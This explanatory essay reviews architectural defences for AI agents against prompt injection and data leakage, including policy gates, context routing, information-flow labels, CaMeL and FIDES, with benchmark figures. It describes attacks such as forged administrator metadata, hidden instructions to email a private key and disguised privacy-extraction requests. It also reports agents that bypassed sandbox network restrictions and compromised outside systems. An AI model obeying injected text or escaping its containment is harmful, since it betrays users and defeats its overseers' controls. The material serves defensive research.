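In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that training alone can never guarantee authorisation, the property that a system never takes an action or transfers data against its policy. A typical system joins the builder's rules, the user's request and outside documents into one sequence of tokens, so the model has to infer which parts are commands. Attackers can imitate whatever features the model has learned to associate with commands. For any such model, some text will therefore make it treat untrusted material as a trusted instruction "with non-zero probability".

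Bhattarai and Vu compare this to attacks in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers solved that problem by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately. For agents, they propose a gate made of ordinary code. The model can only propose actions from a fixed list, and the gate checks each proposal against a policy before the action runs. If hidden text in a document leads the model to propose emailing a private key to a stranger, the gate blocks the email, even though the attack worked on the model.

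An AI agent ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office and talked with customers on Slack. GPT-Red got the agent to cut an item's price to $0.50 by including made-up metadata that labeled the message as coming from an administrator. Slack records which account sent each message, so code could have checked the sender before changing the price.

Bhattarai and Vu overstate the premise that attackers can imitate any command. Chat software can encode role markers as special tokens that outside text cannot produce, which gives the model an unforgeable sign of where text came from. But the model still has to learn to act on that sign.

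The conclusion about non-zero probability is also weaker than it sounds, because it would be true even of a model that obeyed an injected command once in a trillion runs. A model that samples from its full range of possible outputs gives each of them some positive probability. Bhattarai and Vu's proof is only a sketch, and it doesn't show that an attacker can find text that works often enough to be useful. Adaptive tests provide better evidence, such as the one in which attackers succeeded against Argon in 34 of 100 scenarios.

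A guarantee also doesn't have to be deterministic. Cryptography is secure even though an attacker has a tiny chance of guessing a key, because there are mathematical reasons to expect that chance to stay tiny. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) accepts such probabilistic protection but points out that a language model used as a monitor has no comparable bound. A builder therefore needs enforcement outside the model to get a guarantee, but may not need a guarantee if a successful attack would do little harm.

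Bhattarai and Vu also claim that their design is sufficient for authorisation. This is true almost by definition if the gate's code is correct and every action passes through it, but real systems often don't meet these conditions. For example, the coding tool Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for a common network test that could also send data out.

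In another case, OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes with some model-level safeguards turned off. With no outside attacker directing them, the agents used a shared software-package service to communicate with each other and get around network restrictions, then compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes both failures to incomplete enforcement and argues that neither shows containment to be impossible. Still, a deterministic rule can fail if it misses one route. Bhattarai and Vu set targets for testing their design, such as wrongly blocking less than 5% of legitimate work, but report no experiments.

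### What a policy cannot cover

A gate enforces only its written policy. If the policy lets an assistant email the user's colleagues, the gate will also allow an insulting email to them. If B gives a report a 5 because of a hidden instruction, no gate can block the score, since 5 is permitted. Training B to resist such instructions would help.

Policies for agents are also hard to write. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs permission only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the permissions have to change. Rules such as "do not share sensitive data" are even harder to write, because what counts as sensitive depends on the context.

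Some instructions in outside text are also useful. An agent learns how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, and an issue may refer to another issue that the agent should read. A policy that stopped agents from acting on anything they read would make them much less useful. A well-trained model can often tell whether an instruction fits the user's request.

Model-level defences also require little work from builders, who can switch to a more resistant model without writing a policy. The model's developer does most of the work. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train GPT-Red as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model.

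These defences keep improving, as the table of Gemini models shows, but better models also produce better attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) says that no model is completely immune and that it aims to make attacks "much harder, costlier, and more complex". That may be enough to deter an attacker with little to gain. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* supports using both kinds of defence and objects only to relying on the model alone.

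### A privacy rule that depends on noticing a request

Even a detailed rule can fail if the model has to decide when it applies. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (September 2026), Shim, Karim and colleagues tested assistants that held someone's private information, such as a mental health diagnosis, while another person tried to obtain it. The attacks used ordinary requests and no prompt injection.

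The researchers tested privacy prompts that an earlier project, SPR, had developed through repeated simulated attacks. One told the assistant to verify consent. A more elaborate one set out a strict procedure for requests for information, in which the assistant had to run an identity check, message the person concerned, and wait for their reply. The assistant started these steps only if it recognised a request for information.

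Shim and colleagues disguised their requests for private information. They asked the assistant to contribute to a shared document, or to tidy a list of true and false records, where the entries it kept revealed which were true. They also split a task between email and a shared page so that the assistant would not connect the request with the disclosure. The table shows the share of private items that leaked, including results for FlowSeal, the researchers' own defence.

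| Attack | Consent prompt | Strict procedure | FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared document | 31.8% | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Tidying a list | 54.7% | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Two channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 2.2% |

The strict procedure had leaked only 1.9% to 3.0% of items under SPR's own attacks, but it did worse than the simpler prompt against the new ones. Shim and colleagues suggest that, at least for the two-channel attack, the simpler prompt did better because its consent check applied to everything the assistant sent.

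FlowSeal's code intercepts every attempt to write or share something and looks up the recipient, so the assistant no longer decides when to check. If the recipient is unknown, a separate model call compares the proposed text with the protected records and returns "safe" or "blocked". This call doesn't receive the conversation, so the attacker's framing of the task can't directly influence it. When the researchers removed the interception but kept FlowSeal's prompt, leakage in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 28.4%.

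FlowSeal still depends on a model's judgment. When the researchers replaced the checking model with a rule that allowed everything, 24.9% of items leaked. With a rule that blocked everything, 1.3% leaked, but the assistant completed none of its harmless tasks. With the checking model, it completed 72.4% of them, compared with 75.9% under the simple consent prompt and 44.7% under the strict procedure. The researchers prove that protected information cannot reach an unauthorised recipient unless the checking model makes a mistake. This guarantee is weaker than the one Bhattarai and Vu want, because their gate contains no language model.

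FlowSeal also often failed to share information when it should have. In tests where the person concerned would agree to disclosure if asked, it shared only 32.7% of the items, while the prompt-based defences shared 61.0% to 85.6%. Its assistant asked for consent less often.

The main tests used DeepSeek-V3.2, and two other older models gave similar results for the shared-document attack. Newer models might recognise more of the disguised requests. Shim and colleagues left prompt injection out of their study. The checking model reads whatever the assistant proposes to send, so an attacker who got the assistant to copy an instruction into its message might influence the check.

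## Routing information in code

To hide one score from one judge, code-level routing needs only a function without a parameter for the score. In larger systems, with more components and more data, the score can reach the judge by paths that are harder to spot.

### Building the routing step by step

The builder starts by listing every data item. The scoring system has a rubric, the original report, A's score, A's comments and the revision. It also has items that are easy to overlook, such as the author's name, the file name and the attempt number.

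The next step is to write down which component may receive which item. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents such permissions as a graph, with an arrow from each source to every recipient that may receive its data. If a message combines data from several sources, each source needs an arrow to the recipient. A note that mentions both the report and A's score may therefore go only to components allowed to receive both.

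Suppose the builder wants B to judge the revision as a piece of text, without A's opinion. A may then have the rubric and the report, the reviser may have the report and A's comments, and B may have the rubric and the revision. In outline:

```
ALLOWED = {                    # item in the store -> heading the model sees
    "A":       {"rubric": "Rubric", "report": "Report"},
    "reviser": {"report": "Report", "comments_A": "Comments"},
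    "B":       {"rubric": "Rubric", "revision": "Report"},
}

def make_record(component, store):
    return [(heading, check_type(item, store[item]))
            for item, heading in ALLOWED[component].items()]

def render(record):
    return "\n\n".join(heading + ":\n" + text for heading, text in record)

def run(component, store):
    context = render(make_record(component, store))
    log(component, context)
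    return call_model([context])         # a new message list every time

store = {"rubric": rubric, "report": report}
store["score_A"], store["comments_A"] = parse_review(run("A", store))
store["revision"] = run("reviser", store)
store["score_B"], store["comments_B"] = parse_review(run("B", store))
```

The store holds everything, but a component receives an item only if `ALLOWED` lists it. If someone later adds A's confidence rating to the store, no component receives it until someone also adds it to `ALLOWED`. With a list of forbidden items instead, every component would receive the new rating by default.

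`make_record` copies the permitted items into a record and checks their types. `render` turns that record into text and never receives the store, so it can't print the score by accident. *Rethinking Scientific Discovery in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes SCION, a research system that also assembles a typed record for each agent and then writes the prompt from it.

B sees the revision under the heading "Report". The heading "Revision" would reveal to B that the text had already been reviewed, as the revision note did in the experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues.

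`parse_review` splits A's reply into a number from 0 to 5 and a comment, so the program can pass on the comment alone. The reviser still learns the score if A's comment includes something like "this is a 2 at best", and even a tactful comment gives a good idea of it. That is acceptable here, but it wouldn't be if A's score were confidential.

The log should contain the exact text that the program sends, after any shortening. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, studied an agent whose surrounding code shortened long tool results before the model read them. They recorded both the full and the shortened results, since the loss could be seen only by comparing the two.

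### Fresh contexts and process isolation

In the outline, every call starts with a new message list, so B receives nothing from A's conversation. Hagag, Anderson and colleagues used the same mechanism in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026), which compares 13 arrangements of agents built with the Inspect framework. In their "star" arrangement, an orchestrator model gives jobs to specialists, such as one that only clicks and one that only fills in forms.

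For each job, the framework creates a new state object whose message list contains one user message, the orchestrator's instruction. The specialist doesn't see the original task, the orchestrator's reasoning or the other specialists' results "unless the orchestrator explicitly pastes them". Hagag and colleagues call this a structural property of the framework, as opposed to a convention in the prompt. (It also has a cost, because a specialist that can't see the whole task may not notice that the task is harmful.)

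Some programming languages for agents include this separation. In *Turn* (2026), a new agent starts with an empty context, and changes to one agent's context never affect another's. In *LACUNA* (2026), a programmer can isolate a subagent by wrapping its call in a function. The subagent can then access the function's arguments but none of the caller's local variables. It can also access the file's top-level definitions, so it could still read a score stored there.

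Pirch and colleagues compare fresh contexts to processes in an operating system. When a script runs several programs, each has its own memory and can't read the others'. They exchange results only through explicit channels, such as a temporary file or a pipe that feeds one program's output into the next.

The four agents that Pirch and colleagues studied had no deliberate policy of this kind, so a faulty or malicious tool result can influence every later step. Earlier results sometimes disappear when an agent summarizes a long conversation, but only as a side effect of saving space. Pirch and colleagues propose giving each tool call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit inputs and outputs. They argue that this is feasible but don't test it.

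Process isolation limits which paths data can take but doesn't check the data sent along them. If one program writes a password into a pipe, the next program receives it. Fresh contexts have the same limitation, so the builder still has to find every path into B's context.

### Channels that builders miss

| Channel | How A's verdict can reach B | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Message history | B continues a conversation that contains A's reply | Start a new message list |
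| Shared memory and retrieval stores | B searches past reviews and finds A's review of the same report | Search only items that B may have |
| Files | B lists a folder and opens `scores.csv` | Give B its own folder |
| Tool results | A tool that fetches the revision returns the whole database record, including the last score | Return only permitted fields |
| Error messages and retries | An error message quotes the record that failed to load | Return a fixed error code |
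| Attempt numbers and file names | The file name is `report_attempt3.txt` | Use neutral names |
| Order and length | The program sorts reports by A's score before B reads them | Shuffle the reports |
| The call itself | The program calls B only if A's score is below 4.0 | Call B for every report |

When an agent finishes after an Inspect handoff, the framework also appends its messages to the shared history by default, according to UK AISI. If A and B both run this way, B reads A's reasoning. A built-in filter keeps only A's last message, but that message probably contains the score.

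Messages between agents often contain more than the recipient needs. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) describes a scheduling agent that sent a patient's complete medical record to another agent to arrange an appointment, then returned a clean confirmation to the user. In tests of five older models, protected data leaked through messages between agents in 68.8% of runs, through shared memory in 46.7%, and through final outputs in 27.2%.

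In 41.7% of runs, data leaked only inside the system, so a check on final outputs would have missed about three fifths of the runs that leaked. El Yagoubi and colleagues count any sharing between agents beyond what the task requires as a leak, so the percentages don't show how often an outsider saw the data.

Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, took 485 scenarios from the same benchmark and added agents that had no permission to see the protected data. Even without an attacker, the data reached at least one added agent in 35% to 50% of scenarios, depending on how the agents were connected. Delegation messages caused these disclosures, because an agent that hands over a job tends to retell the whole task. The share of scenarios with any leak hardly changed, at 61% to 63%. These figures are for one open model, Qwen3-32B.

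Shared memory can carry information from one session to the next. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a cooking assistant stores one user's grocery budget and later mentions it to another user. Tests that clear the agent's memory between tasks can't detect this. When components share a retrieval store, the program has to check permissions before it searches. If it finds the five best matches and then removes a forbidden one, the component that requested them receives only four, which can reveal that a fifth exists.

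*Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) suggests that dividing memory between agents may be more durable than filtering prompts.

A retry can reveal a verdict even if the program deletes the error message. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* documents an option that lets an agent submit another answer only if its first was incorrect, so an agent that gets a second attempt can infer that its first answer failed. Similarly, if the program calls B only when A's score is below 4.0, anyone who can see the call learns that A scored below 4.0. Researchers call this an implicit flow.

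Leaks through length are harder to notice. Suppose a program joins A's comments and the revision, cuts the result to 6,000 characters, and then removes the comments. B sees up to 5,700 characters of the revision if the comments took up 300, but at most 4,500 if they took up 1,500. Harsh comments are often longer, so B would see less of the reports that A disliked, even though B's context contains nothing that A wrote.

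Sehgal and colleagues found that a similar cut by the harness removed the endings of 3,827 of 11,189 tool results, about a third. In these shortened results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls, while another reached it in only 4.7% because it came later in the text.

### Comparing contexts byte for byte

Routing information in code allows an exact test that prompt instructions don't. The tester changes the protected item, keeps all the permitted inputs the same, and checks whether the program would send B exactly the same bytes.

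```
saved = load_saved_run()
requests = set()
for score in [None, 0.0, 2.1, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0]:
    saved["score_A"] = score
    requests.add(request_bytes("B", saved))
assert len(requests) == 1
```

`request_bytes` must return everything the program would send, including the instructions, tool descriptions, model name, settings and any reference to a stored conversation. The scores 3.9 and 4.0 are on either side of the pass mark, so the program may take a different branch for each. `None` covers cases where A fails to return a score.

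If the requests are identical, B's output has the same probabilities for every score on the list, regardless of the model's weights. The test requires no model calls, while measuring a ten-point difference in acceptance rates takes about 385 runs for each of two scores.

A prompt-level instruction always fails this test, because the score is part of the request.

The test covers only the scores and the saved run that the tester tries. To extend the result to every score, the builder has to read the code and confirm that no code that assembles B's request can access the score. This is feasible for the short outline above, but much harder if `check_type` or `log` also reads from a database.

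Timestamps and random identifiers make requests differ for harmless reasons, so the tester should hold the clock and the random seed constant. Ignoring these differences is riskier, because a timestamp can reveal how long component A took.

If B uses tools, its context grows as it works. The tester can replay B's recorded replies and compare the context before each reply. A replay covers only the recorded tool calls, and B might open a different file next time, so the builder also has to restrict what the tools can reach.

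A broader version of the test replays the whole program with recorded replies in place of all the models. The tester changes the score in A's reply and compares the full sequence of requests between runs. This catches a program that calls B only after a low score, which a test of B's context alone would miss. To catch leaks through memory, the replay has to start before the program saves the protected item and continue into the next user's session.

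Sehgal and colleagues studied their harness by replaying 864 recorded tool results through the old cutting rule and a corrected one, without calling a model. The old rule broke every result that was over the limit, and the corrected rule broke none.

Comparing behaviour is less conclusive. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran pairs of executions that differed only in a protected value, and kept 244 pairs in which neither execution disclosed it. They trained a classifier to tell the two apart from features of the agents' behaviour, such as the number of tool calls. After five turns, the classifier was right 56.6% of the time. Ogundoyin and Ikram concluded that this signal came from how they had built the data, not from hidden influence of the protected value, because one member of each pair had always run first and the classifier could have been detecting the order of the runs.

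### When a language model decides what to forward

In the star arrangement, code ensures that each specialist starts with a fresh context and sees only the orchestrator's instruction. But a language model writes that instruction, so its contents depend on the orchestrator's prompt. Hagag and colleagues prompted their orchestrators to give narrow instructions and not forward the full task, and observed that they did so.

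An orchestrator that has read A's score can mention it to B. Even if it doesn't, the score can influence how it words B's instructions. For example, it might ask B to "check carefully whether the sourcing is now adequate" after a 2.1 but to "give this a final look" after a 3.9. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes the connection between an orchestrator and its subagents as "fundamentally a prompt", and no typed contract limits what the orchestrator writes.

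In OpenAI's example of its built-in multi-agent feature, the developer asks a root model in ordinary English to review a code change with three agents, one each for correctness, security and missing tests. The developer's program doesn't specify what each reviewer receives. If the root model starts the security reviewer after reading the correctness findings, nothing in the request prevents it from passing them on. A developer who needs independent reviews can make three separate calls from code and give only the results to a fourth.

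Builders let a model choose which context to pass on because its choices can improve results. In a test on 50 tasks, *AOrchestra* (2026) found that subagents did better with context selected by the orchestrator than with no context or the full context.

The safest remedy is to have code forward the information. The orchestrator returns only the name of the next component, and `run` assembles the context from the permission list. The orchestrator can still choose when and how often to call B, and those choices can reveal information about the score. Using a fixed sequence of calls removes this channel, as does withholding the score from the orchestrator, which may only need a signal that A has finished.

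If the orchestrator must send a message, the builder can give the message a fixed form, which limits the leak but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose the orchestrator picks one of four tasks for B, such as "check sources" or "check arithmetic". Each message can then carry at most two bits, which is enough to reveal to B whether A's score was low or high. Three such messages have 64 possible combinations, so they could encode the score to one decimal place, since a score from 0.0 to 5.0 has 51 possible values.

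The form also has to exclude free text, because a model could write A's score in it. For example, OpenAI's Agents SDK lets developers define a typed record for a handoff, but the example in its documentation has one field, `reason`, which accepts any text.

A weaker remedy is to leave the messages as free text and remove protected values before delivery. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter, RECONS, that detects protected values and replaces them only if the recipient isn't authorized to have them. It cut the rate of unauthorized disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% and preserved 94.1% of authorized disclosures. Removing every detected value for every recipient gave a similar rate of unauthorized disclosure, 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of authorized disclosures.

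RECONS had failed to detect the value in 95.5% of the remaining disclosures. A permission list avoids this weakness for items that code stores separately, because the code doesn't have to find them in a paragraph of text.

### Chains of summaries

In a chain, each component passes its output to the next. Suppose A's review goes to a summarizer, the summary goes to an editor that writes a plan, and the plan goes to the reviser. The summary might describe "substantial problems" after a low score and "a few loose ends" after a high one. Neither phrase states the score, but the score can still affect the plan and the revision.

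If the summary is the only link, later components can't recover information that it has lost, a result known as the data-processing inequality. Repeated summarizing reduces the information about a score but doesn't reliably remove it all. Suppose low and high scores are equally likely, and each of three steps preserves the difference 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The text carries 0.53 bits about whether the score was low or high after one step and 0.20 bits after three. A reader of the final text can still guess correctly 76% of the time.

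The identical-context test can't detect this leak if it holds the revision fixed, because B's context is then the same whatever the score was. Data labels are meant to track which text came from which source.

### Why local limits don't guarantee a global one

A chain can also accumulate information, because each component may have its own secrets. A builder might limit how much each component reveals about its own secret and assume that this makes the final output safe. In *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026) studied what such limits imply for the whole chain.

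In their model, component i receives the previous output, some public data and a secret S_i, and produces the output O_i. I(O_i; S_i) is the number of bits that the output reveals about the secret on average, and the builder keeps it to at most ε_i. For a chain of N components, they prove that

```
I(O_N; S_1, ..., S_N) ≤ 2^(N−1) ε_1 + 2^(N−2) ε_2 + ... + 2 ε_(N−1) + ε_N
```

With five components and a limit of 0.1 bits each, the final output can reveal at most 3.1 bits about all the secrets together. This bound multiplies the first component's limit by 16 and the last component's by 1. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri interpret this as leakage growing as it passes through the chain, and recommend the strictest limits for the earliest components.

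However, the formula is only an upper limit, and a much smaller one follows from the same assumptions. An inequality in their own proof gives

```
I(O_i; S_1, ..., S_i) = I(O_i; S_i) + I(O_i; S_1, ..., S_(i−1) | S_i)
                      ≤ ε_i + I(O_(i−1); S_1, ..., S_(i−1))
```

The first line splits the leak into what the output reveals about the component's own secret and what it reveals about earlier secrets. The second line uses the data-processing inequality, which applies because the component gets information about earlier secrets only from the previous output. So each component adds at most ε_i to the total, and five components with limits of 0.1 bits each can reveal at most 0.5 bits. The doubling comes from a loose step in the proof and doesn't show that chains amplify leaks.

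The experiments don't show amplification either. In chains of LLaMA-7B models answering medical questions, the average leak rose from 0.49 with two components to 1.05 with five, but this measures what each output reveals about that component's own secret. The theorem takes these amounts as inputs, so their growth doesn't show how leaks combine.

Under these assumptions, local limits add up, but they can fail completely if components share other information. Suppose the first component has a secret bit S_1, and both components know a random bit K. The XOR of two bits is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

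```
O_1 = S_1 XOR K
O_2 = O_1 XOR K = S_1
```

O_1 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the secret is, so it reveals nothing about S_1 to someone who doesn't know K. O_2 reveals nothing about the second component's own secret. Both components meet a limit of zero bits, yet the final output is exactly S_1. The theorem rules this case out by assuming that later components learn about earlier secrets only through the chain.

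This can happen in ordinary software when one component replaces a customer's name with a random case number and the next has access to the table that links case numbers to names. The theorem also does not cover related secrets or an observer who can read several outputs in the logs.

Such combinations may be uncommon when nobody is trying to create them. Ogundoyin and Ikram examined 172,949 pairs of agents in their test runs and found no pair whose combined information revealed a protected value that neither agent had alone. But they didn't design the scenarios to include a source of such combinations, such as a shared lookup table. A builder who checks each permission separately could easily miss the danger, because neither the case number nor the second component's access to the table looks like a leak on its own.

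## Tracking data with labels and checking it before each action

A permission list works when the builder knows every item and every component before the program runs. But an assistant that handles someone's inbox chooses its steps as it goes. It may read three emails, open an attachment one of them mentions, search the web and then write a reply, so nobody can list in advance what its context will contain. The assistant has to read email to be useful, but if it can also send freely, any stranger's email can influence what it sends.

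Information-flow control attaches the rules to the data instead of the route. Microsoft's developer post *Information-flow control* describes software that labels each piece of data the agent takes in, gives anything produced from that data a combined label, and checks the labels before each action.

### How labels combine

A confidentiality label lists who may read a piece of data. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dan may read another. Only Ben and Cara may read a text based on both, because Ana and Dan each lack access to one of its sources:

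```
{Ana, Ben, Cara} ∩ {Ben, Cara, Dan} = {Ben, Cara}
```

An integrity label records how much the system trusts the data's source. The simplest version has two values, trusted and untrusted, and a text based on both kinds of data is untrusted. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes a finer version that lists everyone who could have written the data. When data is combined, the new label is the union of these lists, because any of the writers could have affected the result.

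Combining labels never makes data less restricted. The combined label, called the join, is the least strict label that is at least as strict as each original.

Labels can prevent accidental leaks even when nobody is attacking the agent. In an example from Microsoft, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco, who isn't supposed to know the figures yet, has also emailed Alex. Once the agent has read both emails, the permitted readers of anything it writes are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the permitted readers would be {Alex, Marco} and the reply could go out.

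### Why a model's output takes the label of its whole context

Software can trace which variables went into a result in ordinary code, but nobody can rule out from a language model's output that a particular email in the context affected it. The system therefore labels the output with the join of all the labels in the context, including those of text that probably made no difference.

This rule catches the leak through the revision, which a byte-for-byte comparison of component B's contexts missed. Suppose A, the reviser and B may all read the report, but only A and the reviser may read A's comments. The reviser reads both, so the revision may go only to A and the reviser. The label correctly records that the revision depends on A's comments, but it also stops B from reading the text it is supposed to score. The builder would have to declassify the revision, which means making a deliberate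 exception for it.

A less strict method identifies the messages that influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response needs only the combined label of those messages. Costa and colleagues mention this method but use the simpler rule.

### Where the check sits

The model can propose any action, but ordinary code checks the labels before a tool runs. Costa and colleagues use two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, a tool call with real consequences may run only if the model chose it in a trusted context. Under the permitted-flow policy, data may leave only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers. The check uses only the labels, so no wording in an email can change the result.

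Each policy allows some actions that the other can block. With permitted flow alone, a hostile email could still make the agent send a message, but only to people already allowed to read the message's contents. With trusted action alone, the agent could send a private document to someone who isn't on the document's list of readers, on the assumption that the user intended this.

Microsoft's sample policy for posting to a Teams channel combines them. If the agent's context is trusted, the code allows the post. Otherwise, it looks up the channel's members and allows the post if all of them already have permission to read the content. If some don't, it asks the user and names the people who would gain access.

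### Two models and a controller

Once a plain agent with labels reads its first untrusted email, its context becomes untrusted, and it can no longer take any action that requires a trusted context. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had already proposed a way to keep untrusted text out of the main model's context.

His design uses two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works as follows:

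1. The privileged model asks for the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller inserts the summary on the user's screen.

The privileged model receives only the names of the variables. If the email contains an instruction to delete every message in the inbox, the quarantined model may follow it, but it has no tool for deleting anything. Willison allows one exception, where the quarantined model picks from a fixed set of categories and code confirms that its answer is one of them before passing it to the privileged model.

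Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection.

### CaMeL: following each value through a program

The dual-model pattern protects the choice of actions but not the values used in them. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the privileged model will send the document there even though it never received a hostile instruction.

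Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, describes how Google DeepMind's paper *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* identified this flaw and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For Bob's document, the program might look like this:

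```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting")
address  = quarantined_model(notes, "Bob's email address")
name     = quarantined_model(notes, "the document Bob asked for")
document = fetch_document(name)
send(document, to=address)
```

A custom interpreter runs the program and records which values each variable came from. Here `address` came from `notes`, which other people can edit, so `address` is untrusted. The policy for `send` requires a trusted recipient. If the user has already approved the address, the interpreter sends the document. Otherwise, it can ask the user.

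CaMeL's tags, called capabilities, can record where a value came from and who may read it. Girrens and Wang (2026) point out in *SPA* that this allows more detailed rules than simply comparing labels, but makes the protection depend on each tool's policy being correct. The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to specify and maintain these policies.

The design has a side benefit for privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on the user's own machine could do it. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the request but not the notes.

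### FIDES: hiding only what would change the label

CaMeL's privileged model never receives the tools' outputs, so it can't change its plan in response to them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft. A FIDES agent can read hidden data, but its context then takes on that data's label, and it may lose access to some actions.

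FIDES also hides less, putting a tool result into a variable only if reading it would make the context's label stricter. Suppose a tool returns an email whose date is trusted but whose subject and body are not. An agent with a trusted context sees the date, with variable names in place of the subject and body. If the context is already untrusted, the agent sees the whole email, because hiding it would no longer protect anything.

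The agent can read a variable, pass it to a tool without reading it, or send it to a quarantined model with a question. The quarantined model's answer goes into another variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of everything the model read.

### One email task, three agents

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize the top three emails in the inbox and send the summary to a colleague, Ben. The user's request is trusted, but the emails are not. The table shows how the trusted-action policy applies to three designs that Costa and colleagues compare on a nearly identical task.

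| Step | Plain agent | Agent that passes variables | Agent with variables and a quarantined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the request | Context: trusted | Context: trusted | Context: trusted |
| Read three emails | Emails enter the context, which becomes untrusted | Emails go into variable 1 (untrusted); context stays trusted | Emails go into variable 1 (untrusted); context stays trusted |
| Write the summary | Agent writes it; context: untrusted | Agent has to open variable 1; context becomes untrusted | Quarantined model writes it into variable 2 (untrusted); context stays trusted |
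| Send it to Ben | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed |

The quarantined model lets the agent decide to send a message, and to whom, without reading the emails. If the user had wanted the emails forwarded unchanged, passing variables would have been enough, because the agent could have sent variable 1 without opening it.

The summary is still untrusted. An instruction in one of the emails could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and Ben would receive it. The builder could also require the message's text to be trusted, but this would block the task.

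The permitted-flow policy adds a check on who may read the emails. Suppose the permitted readers of three emails are {user, Ana, Ben}, {user, Ben} and {user, Ben, Cara}. The summary's readers are those common to all three, {user, Ben}, so the agent may send it to Ben but not to Cara.

Some tasks require the agent to learn something from the emails before it can choose an action. If the user asks it to add a meeting to the calendar only if an email requests it, the agent has to know whether any email does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no and record that restriction in the answer's label. The policy may then let the agent read the answer and still create the meeting, because the emails have contributed only one bit to its decision. A second call to the quarantined model extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar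 without reading its contents.

### The first results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no injections succeeded against either agent.

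The policy check therefore stopped the attacks, and the variables mainly let the agent finish more tasks under that check. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent (GPT-4o) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Plain, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

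FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average across the four environments, 8 percentage points more than the plain agent with checks. The unprotected agent completed 84%. FIDES did worse in the travel environment, where the policies allowed most tools to run in an untrusted context, so hiding data had no benefit. GPT-4o also often used variables incorrectly there. With OpenAI's reasoning model o1, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%, and its average lead over the plain agent with checks grew to 16 points.

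Many of the remaining failures were intentional. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, perhaps to schedule a payment. The trusted-action policy forbids this, and the labels don't show whether a bill is genuine or forged.

The figure of zero injections also depends on how the researchers labelled the data. AgentDojo has no labels, so they marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know where attacks would appear. The researchers also excluded a few cases that AgentDojo counted as successful attacks, either because the policy had blocked or deliberately allowed the action, or because the attack had changed only some text.

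By 2026, AgentDojo was too easy to be much use as a security test. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left it out because leading models resisted its injections without any defence. AgentDojo is still useful for measuring how many legitimate tasks the checks prevent.

### Counting the actions that need approval

The comparison with an unprotected agent leaves out human supervision. Many agents ask the user before taking any action with consequences. GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, reads files on its own but asks for approval before making other tool calls. Kolluri and colleagues argue that earlier studies compared labelled agents working without approvals to unprotected agents that would need many approvals in practice.

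They count how many actions need approval across all the tasks an agent completes. With labels, an action needs approval only if it fails the policy check. They also measure the share of tasks an agent completes with at most a given number of approvals. The table shows their AgentDojo results for OpenAI's o3-mini, an older reasoning model.

| Agent | Approvals across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
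|---|---|---|
| Plain, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
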